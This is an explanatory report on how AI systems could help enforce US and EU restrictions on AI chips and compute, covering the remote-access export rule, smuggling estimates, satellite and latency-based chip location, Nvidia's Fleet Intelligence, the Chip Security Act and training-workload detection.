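# Using AI to monitor and enforce compute and data restrictions, and its legal status

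## The restrictions and what it takes to enforce them

An AI model is made from three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Training data are the text, images, code and other records from which a model learns. Algorithms are the procedures, written as software, that turn those records into a model. Compute is the processing power used to train the model and later run it for users. Large models need so much compute that developers install thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI, in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip.

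Governments restrict access to compute and, under separate rules, to some kinds of data. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 and their rental to certain foreign companies since November 2026. The European Union places extra duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. Enforcing such rules requires finding out what happens in buildings that belong to someone else, often in another country. AI systems could do some of the enforcement work, from sorting customs records to cutting off a customer's access.

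### Why the controls fall on chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual argument for controlling compute rather than data or algorithms. The argument rests on four properties of compute. A large training run is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, because they are physical objects and whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, because each has a rated speed and an inspector can count them. And very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the H100, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates it, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced fabrication requires. Data and algorithms are harder to control. Anyone who has a dataset, for example, can copy it without taking it from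 its owner, and the copy doesn't go through customs.

The argument holds best for chips sold as goods and less well for computing power rented as a service. When a company in Shenzhen rents H100s in Malaysia over the internet, no chip crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Outsiders can see that the data centre draws power, but not which customer is using it. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as easy to measure, report and verify, but this is much less true of one tenant's share of a cluster last month than of chips in a stockroom.

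Compute is also only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what governments care about. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, cites estimates that every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling training compute would. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models each year. Sastry and colleagues add that specialised models trained with little compute could still be dangerous, and they advise regulators not to regulate small-scale compute, partly to protect privacy.

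### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers.

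The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts from a presumption of denial for direct sales of advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, made one exception. BIS now reviews exports to China and Macau case by case if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, as Nvidia's H200 does. Under the policy, shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples. The buyer must also run know-your-customer checks, which establish who its own customers are, so that no barred party uses the chips remotely. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), confirmed on 24 November that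 the presumption of denial still applied to all other direct sales.

For years, renting was a gap in these controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not state whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips seemed able to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced worldwide licensing by country tier, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

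BIS moved to close the gap with an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency takes comments and may still revise it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Its main requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers must have a licence if they know that the hardware will be used in a data centre that gives more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from listed countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' ratings.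 A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The listed countries are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, of which Katten names 24, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The rule reaches well beyond the first sale:

- The threshold applies across "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as one, so an operator cannot escape it by spreading a customer over several connected buildings.
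- It covers indirect access. A customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, brings the data centre within the rule.
- Chips already in place can fall under it. If an operator starts to rent them to a listed-country company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, as a summary in the National Law Review (2026) explains, even if the operator had no part in the original export.
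- Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, the law firm Jones Day notes in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre will not or cannot give information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier clears the matter up.
- Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, which is until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

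The one exception is for computing that a customer uses solely to rank or suggest products, services or content, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

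Several points are unsettled. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already required a licence where a listed-country company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. Katten notes that the preamble to the rule, but not its text, appears to require operators who serve recommender systems to get a licence after 90 days. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that existing statute supports every part of the rule. It also notes that existing data centres need a licence to keep providing "significant" computing power, a term BIS never expressly defines. Anyone who programs a system to apply the rule has to settle these questions or have the system pass them to a person.

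The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point). Developers may exceed this threshold, but since August 2025 those who do have had to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the total includes initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, whereas most estimates of training compute cover only the final run of initial training.

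### Limiting capacity and limiting a training run

The American figure and the European one both measure compute, but they measure different things, and a worked example makes the difference plain. Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays. That is 16,000 TPP a chip. Divided by 16, a common bit length in training, it gives a speed of 1,000 trillion, or 10^15, operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that they reach 40 per cent of that speed. Then:

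750 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second

10^25 operations ÷ (3 × 10^17 operations a second) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

A Chinese company could rent those 750 chips without bringing the remote-access licence requirement into play, keep them for thirteen months, and end with a model above the European threshold. Other fleet sizes on the same assumptions give this:

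| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Above the US limit? | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 million | No | about 8 years |
| 750 | 12 million | No, exactly at it | about 13 months |
| 1,500 | 24 million | Yes | about 6 months |
| 75,000 | 1.2 billion | Yes | just under 4 days |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the compute used in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, TPP is the car's top speed. A company that rents 1,500 chips for a day exceeds the American limit but uses only about half a per cent of the compute needed to reach the European one. Idle chips count in full towards the American limit but not towards the European one. Training with 8-bit numbers can roughly double the operations an H100 does each second, which could halve the times in the table without changing the chip's TPP.

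Enforcing the American limit and the European threshold therefore requires different evidence. To apply the American limit, an enforcer must know how many chips a customer can use and who ultimately owns that customer. It can establish most of this on any given day from records of chip allocation. What the chips compute does not matter, with a narrow exception for recommender systems. To apply the European threshold, the regulator can ignore the owner's nationality but must add up operations over months, possibly across several sites and stages of training.

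The American limit is also low. WilmerHale notes that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, as a low-volume order. A low limit allows less unlicensed training, but it also means checking many more data centres and customers.

### From suspicion to sanction

Suppose an operator in Malaysia owns 4,000 H100s, imported lawfully some years ago. In December 2026 it begins to rent 1,000 of them, with a combined TPP of 16 million, to a company registered in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. The operator has no licence, and BIS knows none of this. To enforce the rule, officials would have to detect a possible breach, attribute it to someone, decide whether it broke the law, and act.

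Detection often starts when two records that should match do not. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, draws on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed only about 86,000. Trade statistics can show a similar gap. According to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Neither gap proves a crime. In the Malaysian case, the sign of one might be a jump in the power draw of one hall, or a small company with no known products that suddenly pays for a thousand chips.

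In attribution, investigators work from the sign to a finding about particular people. They would trace the Singaporean company's ownership to Shenzhen, establish that it has 1,000 chips rather than 700, and look for other tenants with the same parent, because the threshold applies to linked sites combined. It also matters what the operator knew.

The decision-maker applies the law to those facts by asking whether the operator knew, or thought it highly probable, that the parent was Chinese, whether the tenant only runs product recommendations, and whether the arrangement began before the rule and is still protected by the 90-day period. The response can range from a warning letter, a fine or a refusal of future chips to measures that take effect immediately, such as shutting the tenant out of the cluster or, if the hardware allows it, disabling the chips.

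An AI system could help with any of the four steps, but the legal weight of its output matters more than which step it helps with. In AI-assisted enforcement, the system finds or ranks suspected breaches and an official decides. It might read import records, company registers and power data for every data centre in Malaysia and rank this operator third on a list of forty. A false alarm then takes the official some hours to check and, at worst, subjects the operator to an awkward enquiry.

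In AI-decided enforcement, the system's finding has legal effect unless a person reverses it. If the system identifies the operator's Singaporean tenant as belonging to a Shenzhen parent, suppliers are immediately barred from shipping chips to the operator. An official can lift the ban on appeal, but the operator has to prove the system wrong and bears the loss in the meantime.

In AI-executed enforcement, an AI system carries out the measure, such as revoking the tenant's access or sending the command that disables the 1,000 chips. A person may still make the decision. For example, an official can sign the order and leave an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software with little supervision, to carry it out. The system can also act directly on its own finding, without a person approving the action. A mistake then stops someone's work within seconds, before they can appeal.

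Private firms would run many of these systems. The remote-access rule requires chip suppliers and data centres to do the first checks, and the presumption of knowledge gives a supplier good reason to drop a customer whose owners its screening software cannot identify. Being dropped can hurt a lawful tenant as much as an official ban would, even though no public authority made the decision.

### Officers, chips and the case for AI

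The case for using AI starts from a shortage of enforcement staff. At a congressional hearing in 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 export control officers to check overseas how buyers use controlled goods, as the Indian news site Mangalorean reported in *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. Those officers cover all controlled dual-use products, not only AI chips. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified at the same hearing that chip smuggling was happening and that stopping diversion was his office's priority. He said BIS had about $191 million in funding and had collected roughly $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025.

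Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the compute there. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is 880 times the capacity at which the remote-access rule starts to require a licence.

Epoch estimated its figure in two ways. The first added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted from legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total for cases that never came to light. The second multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. Their closeness is some reassurance, but both estimates depend on guesses. Two cases supply about nine-tenths of the diversion total before scaling. One is the indictment of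 Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion of servers, of which prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China. The other is Megaspeed, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of its missing chips went to China. Epoch assumed a median of 25 per cent for the share of smuggling that comes to light, with a range from 10 to 80, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, is not an independent check, because it and Epoch's resale model both build on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security.

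The figures support the claim that 11 officers are too few to enforce the restrictions through inspections, but they do not show that AI is the remedy. Peters asked for "more agents, more analysts, more overseas export control officers", according to Mangalorean, and journalists and analysts found the two discrepancies in the Malaysian and Megaspeed records by comparing documents. The better argument for AI is that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI found in October 2026, and no government hires inspectors at that rate. The number of chips to track rises more slowly, because part of the increase comes from faster chips. Broadcom's shipments of AI chips, for example, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026 but rose by only about 65 per cent in number.

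The November rule added a kind of breach that Epoch's estimate leaves out, because the estimate covers only chips physically moved into China. An officer who visits the Malaysian data centre can find all 4,000 H100s in their racks and still miss the breach. The evidence is in the rental contract, the tenant's ownership records and the logs that show who used the machines.

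## Finding chips and data centres

An enforcer has to know that a chip exists and roughly where it is before it can find out who is renting it. Import records, satellite images and electricity data can all provide evidence, and recent chips can respond to signals that help to locate them. AI systems could work through this material much faster than a few dozen analysts, but the evidence varies greatly in what it can prove.

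### Company and customs records

Chip smugglers tend to use registered companies with ordinary paperwork. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. An AI system could look for such a company in four steps:

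1. It collects company registers, customs declarations, procurement notices and lists of restricted parties, and extracts the names, addresses, directors and owners. Language models help here, because the documents come in many languages and layouts.
2. It estimates which records refer to the same person or firm. One director may appear in Chinese characters in one register and under two different spellings elsewhere, so the system also compares telephone numbers, addresses and dates.
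3. It joins the matched records into a network, in which ownership, shared directors and shipments link firms and people.
4. It searches the network for short paths between a chip importer and a restricted party, and ranks them by the strength of their links.

Each uncertain link added to a path makes the whole path less certain. Suppose three links connect a Singaporean tenant to a parent company in Shenzhen, and the system gives each link a 90 per cent probability of being correct. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole chain is correct is only 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

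Human analysts already do this kind of work. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, linked Chinese government records, trade data and company data to map three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the analysts found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They also traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some of the high-value shipments had no declared weight, freight cost or insurance, and their values were suspiciously round.

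Anomaly-detection software learns from past declarations the usual value per kilogram of a shipment, its usual route and the fields that traders normally fill in, then scores each new declaration by how far it departs from that pattern. A missing weight alone may be a clerk's mistake, but together with a round value and a first-time importer it might justify a telephone call. The same reasoning applies to whole countries. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire pointed out that the four Southeast Asian countries among the top ten importers buy far more AI chips than their economies' size would suggest. However, a lawful boom in data centres would produce the same pattern.

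The chips found in customs records are probably a tiny fraction of those smuggled. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each, and at that price $13.4 million buys fewer than 450, whereas Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025. C4ADS counted only records that mention the chips explicitly, so its total leaves out any shipment declared as "computer parts". Its third route involved much more money, because it traced the ownership structure behind a single importer of $4.6 billion in chips. Not all of those chips were necessarily smuggled, but AI is probably more useful for tracing owners than for spotting odd declarations.

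None of these figures is an error rate, and an agency could not use them to judge how an AI system would perform. A fair test would give the system records of known smugglers from before they were indicted, mixed with records of ordinary traders, and count both the smugglers it missed and the innocent firms it flagged. Even that test would cover only smugglers who were caught, and they may have been more careless than the rest.

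A finished model can also contain evidence of the hardware used to make it. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* describes a method published by the American researcher Will Depue in November 2026. Before training, a program fills a model with pseudorandom numbers. Their arrangement depends partly on the processor that generates them, and some of it survives training. Depue searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and hardware. He exactly reproduced 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values on a Blackwell B300, a newer Nvidia chip barred from sale to China, but not on an H100. He found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies.

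Depue reports that his method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. If those models are typical, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The method needs published model weights, and it identifies the type of chip but not its location. It therefore could not distinguish a developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia from one that smuggled them into China.

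### Buildings and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. To automate the search, a developer trains an image classifier on pictures of known data centres and other buildings. The classifier learns which features distinguish the two and scores each new building on how likely it is to be a data centre.

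The features fade as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared three sizes of facility:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
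| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten take their measured result from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis. They give no rate of false alarms, which makes the perfect score above 10 MW hard to judge, because a program that labelled every large building a data centre would achieve it too. They also report no separate error rate for infrared images, which they treat together with ordinary ones. In principle, infrared could add evidence that a known site is running, because a data centre gives off more heat as its workload rises.

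The American licence threshold for remote access is far below this limit. By the same rule of thumb, 750 H100s draw about 0.75 MW, a thirteenth of what the classifier reliably found. The operator in Malaysia with 4,000 H100s draws about 4 MW, so satellites could easily miss it.

Electricity records can also help identify data centres, because a busy one draws a high, flat load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw a high, flat load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre does not stand out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. An AI system might separate some of these by their hourly patterns, but the analysis is based on counts of similar-looking customers, not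 on a trial. It also assumes that the utility hands over its records, which a utility in an unfriendly country won't do.

So far, documents have accounted for more AI chips than satellite images have. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (about 78 per cent) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified facilities that house only 15 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to imagery because Epoch looked only for large sites, and it also used permits and company documents to find them. Still, an agency would do well to start with owners and use satellites to check what they declare. A determined state could evade both methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites near the upper end would be hard to hide.

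### What enforcement agencies use now

In published accounts of chip cases, people do most of the investigating. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign parties it names. According to Transformer, Singapore's authorities charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

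Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Senate finding that BIS relied on chipmakers' voluntary compliance. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Customs services automated some of their work long ago. US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Targeting System, for example, scores cargo for inspection. A high score can lead an officer to open a container, but the system can't track the contents after a lawful delivery.

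None of these accounts reports that an AI system found smuggled AI chips. That is weak evidence about what agencies do in private, since they have reasons to keep their methods secret, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence services may have capabilities that open research does not reflect. Companies have been more open about tracking. According to Tom's Hardware, two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, already tracks its AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. Proposals to track exported chips build on similar technology.

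### Location verification

The usual proposal for locating AI chips is to measure communication delay. A trusted computer at a known place, called a "landmark server", sends the chip a signal over the internet and times the round trip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that another device cannot answer in its place. Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate chips because GPS signals barely penetrate a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

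Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond. If the signed reply comes back within 4 milliseconds, then:

Greatest possible distance = 200,000 km a second × 0.004 seconds ÷ 2 = 400 km

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A reply within 4 milliseconds therefore rules Shenzhen out. Detours, busy routers and slow machines can only add delay, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Kuala Lumpur.

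A second server narrows the area. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within a millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of that server as well as within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur. The overlap still includes Singapore, Johor Bahru in Malaysia and the island of Batam in Indonesia. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Johor Bahru is less than 32 km from central Singapore.

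For export control, what matters is usually whether a chip is in China. China is easier to rule out for a chip in Malaysia, which is far away, than for one in northern Vietnam. For example, a 4-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out the Chinese city of Nanning, about 320 km away. Accuracy near China's borders depends on having servers close to the approved data centres.

Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most about 7 per cent of the funding that BIS reported for its work in 2026. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration with H100s used servers that Google already rents out, so the system may not need all the new machines.

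Location verification has limits that better timing would not remove. A chip in a warehouse or without power sends no reply. If 1,000 chips stop replying, their operator may have sold them to a smuggler, but a power cut, a failed network link or a new firewall would also stop the replies. Replies also do not show who is using the chips, so location verification would miss the Malaysian operator's unlicensed rental, just as a visiting officer would.

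AI is useful when there are millions of readings and most are ambiguous, though the distance calculation doesn't need it. A model could learn how long replies from each data centre normally take at each hour, then look for groups of chips whose reply times change together. One chip whose reply slows from 2 to 27 milliseconds probably has a network fault. If 1,000 chips stop replying on the same night and return three weeks later, all about 25 milliseconds slower, someone has more likely moved them. The system could then check whether the operator had reported a move or whether a local power cut explained the outage. Its conclusion would still be a probability, whereas a fast reply proves that a chip is within a certain distance, and an official should know which kind of evidence they have before acting on it.

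### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has a product that does part of this. When the company first described the product's location feature in late 2025, TRT World reported that the feature would be an optional software update. Customers install a small program on the machines that hold the chips, and an Nvidia official said delays in communication with Nvidia's servers would show roughly where the chips are.

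The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a maintenance tool. Nvidia says a program collects temperatures, power use, workload levels and errors and sends them to the company's cloud service. The program is read-only, so it does not change the machines' configuration. Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects. Daily or on request, the service also runs an attestation check, in which a chip signs a statement of its configuration and Nvidia compares it with the expected values. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

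Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but cannot attest them. But the demonstration that Transformer describes used H100s and their built-in keys, so the obstacle may be Nvidia's software more than the chip. Until Fleet Intelligence can attest H100s, readings from the Malaysian operator's 4,000 H100s would be less trustworthy than those from a new Blackwell cluster.

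On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and Fleet Intelligence lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to continue physical checks after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that the company did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what happens to an operator that declines. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside audits.

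Nvidia says the tool currently covers more than 100,000 chips, but no outsider has checked this figure. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's count, which includes other makers' products. The requirement should raise the share, but it applies only to companies that deal openly with Nvidia. Operators also control the machines on which the software runs, so they could remove it. If Nvidia refuses further chips to operators that do, those planning to expand have a strong reason to keep the software running, but a shell company that intends to disappear after one shipment has no such reason.

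### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a bill that would make some form of chip tracking a legal duty rather than a condition set by a supplier. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other representatives introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3447. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text in March 2026.

That text would oblige the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions and compares their deadlines with those of the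 original bill:

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce sets up reporting of failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Obligatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

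If the March text became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030 or not at all. The duty applies when a chip is exported or transferred, so the text as quoted would not cover the Malaysian operator's existing H100s while they stay where they are, unless Commerce counts a change of use as a transfer, as BIS does under the remote-access rule.

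The Act does not necessarily require location signals either, since Commerce could choose periodic on-site audits or inventories instead. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports CSET's finding that signals are the cheapest option and describes them as the hardest to evade.

In July 2025, according to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association and others called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes that they are infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical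 discussions, though never in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia did not confirm this. Its decision on 30 November to impose its own tracking tool makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, at least for the newest chips. The complaint that the requirements are untested is fairer, because a successful demonstration does not measure the error rate under attack.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects, in which a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument against waiting for perfect hardware, though it is weaker for small shipments.

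Manufacturers also fear that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy elsewhere, and objections from Beijing have heightened that fear. Supporters answer that the Act is about locating chips, not disabling them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function. It would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch.

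Rehman, who notes that she has no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak. Her main complaint is that audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the date can bring chips back for the count or move incriminating equipment out, so she wants random or short-notice inspections. She also objects that the bill allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but does not require it to. An AI monitoring system would need that record, because without it the system has no approved location to compare its readings with. Foster also wants to go further, and Infobae reports that he plans a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and to check it before connecting.

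As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Its supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Her sources said the text had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released the final package. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it, so the March deadlines remain provisional.

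## Establishing what chips are used for, and stopping prohibited use

A chip can be used unlawfully without leaving the place it is supposed to be, as the Malaysian operator's 1,000 rented H100s are, so an enforcer has to find out who is using the chips and what for. If the Singaporean tenant claims the American exception for recommender systems, for example, someone has to work out what the tenant's software does, which is hard without reading the code.

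### Customer checks and cloud records

Even before it installs any monitoring, a cloud firm has records of who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips it allocated and for how long, and how it connected them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats a fast network between many chips as a sign that the customer plans large-scale training.

These records can also show that a customer stayed below a compute threshold. Even at their full rated speed, 1,000 H100s need about 116 days to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, or 58 days if the training uses 8-bit numbers. A tenant that rented them for a month therefore cannot have crossed the threshold on those chips. The calculation is less useful if the tenant spreads the training over several cloud firms, because no single firm then knows the total.

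In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that was the basis for the AI reporting requirement. Since November 2026 the remote-access rule's presumption of knowledge has given suppliers a different reason to check.

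Customer checks cost little, but a shell company can produce convincing documents, and a customer that passes may still run workloads it did not declare. The cloud firm or the regulator can detect undeclared workloads only by measuring what the chips do.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification uses patterns in chips' activity to distinguish training from other work. In training, a model makes predictions, calculates how each of its parameters (the numbers it has learned) contributed to the errors, and then updates the parameters. When it serves users (inference), it only makes predictions. Updating the parameters moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. During training in a large cluster, the chips also pause about once a second to exchange results. To build a classifier, a developer records chips doing known work, and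 a program learns which features of the recordings distinguish training from everything else.

The recordings that add the least overhead are readings the chip already produces. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings from Nvidia chips, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling tool increases running time by 1,200 to 5,300 per cent. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training.

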